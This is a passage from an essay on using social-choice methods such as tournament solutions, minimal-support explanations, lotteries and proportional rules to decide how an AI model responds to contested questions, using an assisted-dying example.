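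Getting the majority results right is harder than computing the set from them. A thousand responses make 499,500 pairs, so a preference model has to predict most of the results, and some predictions will be wrong. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) notes that the top cycle and the uncovered set can change abruptly when an estimated majority is close to a tie. The other sets can too. In the assisted-dying case, a wrong prediction that most people prefer a to d would make a the Condorcet winner, and all five sets would then contain only a. The paper replaces membership with a score that changes gradually, but a separate rule must still decide which options to report.

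For a menu of five written behaviors, none of this matters. Anyone can check ten pairwise results by hand.

### Explaining the result

People who lose a vote may accept the outcome more readily if they understand it, but a full table of results explains it poorly. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) describes a shorter explanation called a *minimal support*. This is a collection of pairwise results that guarantees an option is chosen however the other comparisons turn out, and that would lose this guarantee if any result were dropped.

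In the uncovered set, four results are enough to support c:

- c beats d, and d beats a
- c beats e, and e beats b

This gives c a route of at most two steps to every rival, whatever the other six results are. Contet and colleagues proved that with n options, every minimal support for the top cycle or the uncovered set has exactly n − 1 results. These results form a tree that starts from the chosen option, and each route can become one line of a written explanation. A choice from the Copeland set can be much harder to justify, even though the rule looks simpler because it only counts wins. With 100 options and a top score of 60 wins, the smallest support for a Copeland winner contains 3,861 results, compared with 99 for a member of the uncovered set.

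People whose option lost need an explanation more than those whose option won. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) identify the majority results that guarantee an option's rejection. For the uncovered set, n − 1 results are again enough. Four results would show Group 3 why e is excluded: a beats e, b and c, and d beats e. Together they ensure that a covers e, whatever the remaining results are. Explaining why an option is excluded from the top cycle can take far more results, up to 2,500 with 100 options, because the explanation has to show that every member of some group beats every option outside it.

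Neither paper covers the other three sets. For the Banks set, a chain can explain why an option is in the set. For the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, seven of the ten results in the assisted-dying case are enough to fix the whole shortlist. Three show that a, b and d form a cycle. The other four are a's and b's wins over c, and a's and d's wins over e. This list is still short enough to publish. On longer menus, the bipartisan set may be harder to explain, since an option can be out because of its average result against a lottery with unequal probabilities. An explanation from the minimal covering set always includes a specific behavior that does better than the rejected one.

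Contet and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations make voters more willing to accept an outcome, especially voters who fared badly under it. Nobody has yet tested whether minimal supports have this effect. They might also provoke objections. The support for c relies on a win over e, which the uncovered set excludes, and members of group 1 who read it may well ask why that win should count. For someone who values stability, this is an advantage, because the explanation exposes what is wrong with the rule.

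### From a shortlist to one behavior

Whichever set the developer uses, the model still has to respond in some way when a user asks the question. The shortlisted options a, b and d form a cycle with equal margins, so the votes alone cannot determine which one to choose.

An AI could choose an option at random in each conversation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any single answer leaves out some considerations. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when preferences form a cycle, an even distribution reflects people's views better than whichever option training happens to produce.

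Their argument works best when the behaviors differ in content or style, and is weaker when one of them is a refusal. If the model draws a, b or d with equal chances, a user who gets a refusal can ask again. After two attempts, there is an 89 percent chance that the model has discussed the subject at least once. Group 2 nominally gets its preferred behavior in a third of conversations, but hardly ever when a user is persistent. Random choice also undermines equal treatment, because one person may get a full discussion while another in the same situation gets a refusal, purely by chance.

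Making one public draw and applying the result to everyone avoids both problems. Each behavior has the same chance as before, but users can predict what the model will do, and asking again doesn't change it. The drawback is that the outcome for everyone depends on a single draw, and a majority will want to replace whatever it selects. If it selects d, for instance, groups 1 and 3 both prefer b. The developer would therefore need to announce in advance how long the result will stand, and perhaps repeat the draw when that period ends.

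Breaking the tie by the size of the majorities doesn't rely on chance, but it can't settle the choice here because all the margins are equal. Counting how many results would have to change favors a in the uncovered set, though partly because of a's wins over rejected behaviors. A simpler rule is to keep the status quo. If the model already declines to discuss assisted dying, and d is on the shortlist, the developer keeps that behavior. Users benefit from the continuity, but the rule favors whoever chose the current behavior, usually the developer. The rule is easiest to defend when a change would be disruptive and when an earlier vote, rather than the company, chose the current behavior.

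The shortlist could also go back to the groups for discussion. They may find a behavior that was not among the original options, such as setting out both sides and then offering to argue for either one. Similarly, Conitzer and colleagues propose selecting several individual responses and merging them into one list of typical answers. But a merged answer is a new option, and people may not like it better than the answers it combines, so they should vote on it against the other options before the model adopts it. This seems worth the time for the few questions that cause real controversy.

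Sometimes a model doesn't have to choose one behavior, because it can offer several responses and let the user pick. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves that, with suitable training, a random user will like at least one of k responses as much as any given rival response with probability at least k/(k + 1), and that no method can guarantee more. The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each name a response and the user picks a favorite. If all the players use the same equilibrium strategy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). A player who switches to the rival response can't do better than that, so the other k players together still win with probability at least k/(k + 1). The guarantee is one half with one response, as with a maximal lottery, and three quarters with three.

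Drawing more responses from a maximal lottery does not achieve this. If 51 percent of users prefer one response to all others, the lottery returns that response on every draw.

The tournament sets have the same weakness as a source of slates, although Cai and Zheng do not discuss them. If the model offers a, b and d, group 3 gets only its third choice, whereas offering a, c and d would give every group its favorite. The minimal covering set excludes c because it consists of options that can withstand a majority, while a good slate has something for each kind of user. A common decision is necessary only when the behavior affects other people, or when users should not be able to choose for themselves, as with requests for dangerous information. In other cases, there is little reason to use a tournament solution.

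### Objections to counting majorities

A majority vote ignores how much people care. The tournament would be the same even if groups 1 and 2 barely noticed the difference between b and c, while for group 3 that difference determined whether the model was useful at all.

Pairwise comparisons cannot fully show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split might mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

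The usual reply is that people can exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first person pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to 3. Using the median removes this incentive, since it stays at 6 either way. But the median ignores how far below 6 the first person's rating is, which is the information the objectors wanted to include. Ratings would be reasonable where people have little to gain from exaggerating, and majorities where organized groups compete to control the model.

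Majority preferences also don't depend on the sizes of the groups, as long as no group exceeds half of the voters. If groups 1 and 2 each had 49 percent of the voters and group 3 had 2 percent, any two groups would still form a majority, so the tournament and all five sets would be the same. Behavior b, which is nobody's favorite, would have the same place on the shortlist as the favorites of the two large groups.

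Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each group's favorite a probability that reflects the group's size. Pairwise results do not reveal these sizes. Two voters with the rankings abc and cba produce three ties, and so do two with bac and cab, but the favorites are a and c in the first case and b and c in the second. The results do set an upper limit, because anyone whose favorite is x prefers x to every rival. The share of people whose favorite is x can therefore be no larger than the share who prefer x in its worst pairwise result. The proposed rule sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits.

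| Sizes of groups 1, 2 and 3 | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 47% | 2% | 2% | 47% | 2% |

The second row is far more sensible than an equal draw from a, b and d. The first row is less convincing because e gets as much as the three favorites, even though no group ranks e first.

Proportionality also makes a rule's choices less popular. Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Its choices won about 60 percent of comparisons with a movie drawn at random, against 77 percent for Nash learning. But even the worst-served group's favorite got about half of its proportional share, whereas under Nash learning at least one group's favorite got nothing. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because if 51 percent prefer one of two options, a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner must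 give the other 49 percent nothing.

The proportional rule handles near-copies badly, which the paper does not examine. If someone adds a close rewording of option a to the equal-sized case, each of the six options gets a sixth, so the two versions of a have a combined share of 33 percent, up from 20 percent for a alone. Because the rule uses a lottery, users can also ask again until they get the answer they want. The rule therefore suits questions of tone or perspective better than decisions about what a model should refuse.

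A majority may also choose a behavior that wrongs a minority, such as one that demeans its members. Dividing conversations proportionally would not solve this, because it would only make the wrong less frequent and could give a small group that favors a harmful behavior its own share of conversations. It is better to exclude such behaviors before the vote, so that the vote decides only which acceptable behavior the model adopts.

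These limits should be public, general and fixed before anyone votes, because someone who could impose them after seeing the rankings could steer the result while appearing to protect people. For example, if the developer ruled out a in the assisted-dying case, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set would both become b, c and e, group 3's three favorites. Stability doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the deletion of rejected behaviors.

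That leaves the question of who sets them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having people justify their rankings by principles from a fixed menu, and then treating those principles as the voters. But three principles can produce the same cycle as three groups. Majority rule is also harder to justify among principles, because the case for it rests partly on people's claim to equal votes, and it is not obvious that two minor principles should overrule an important one.
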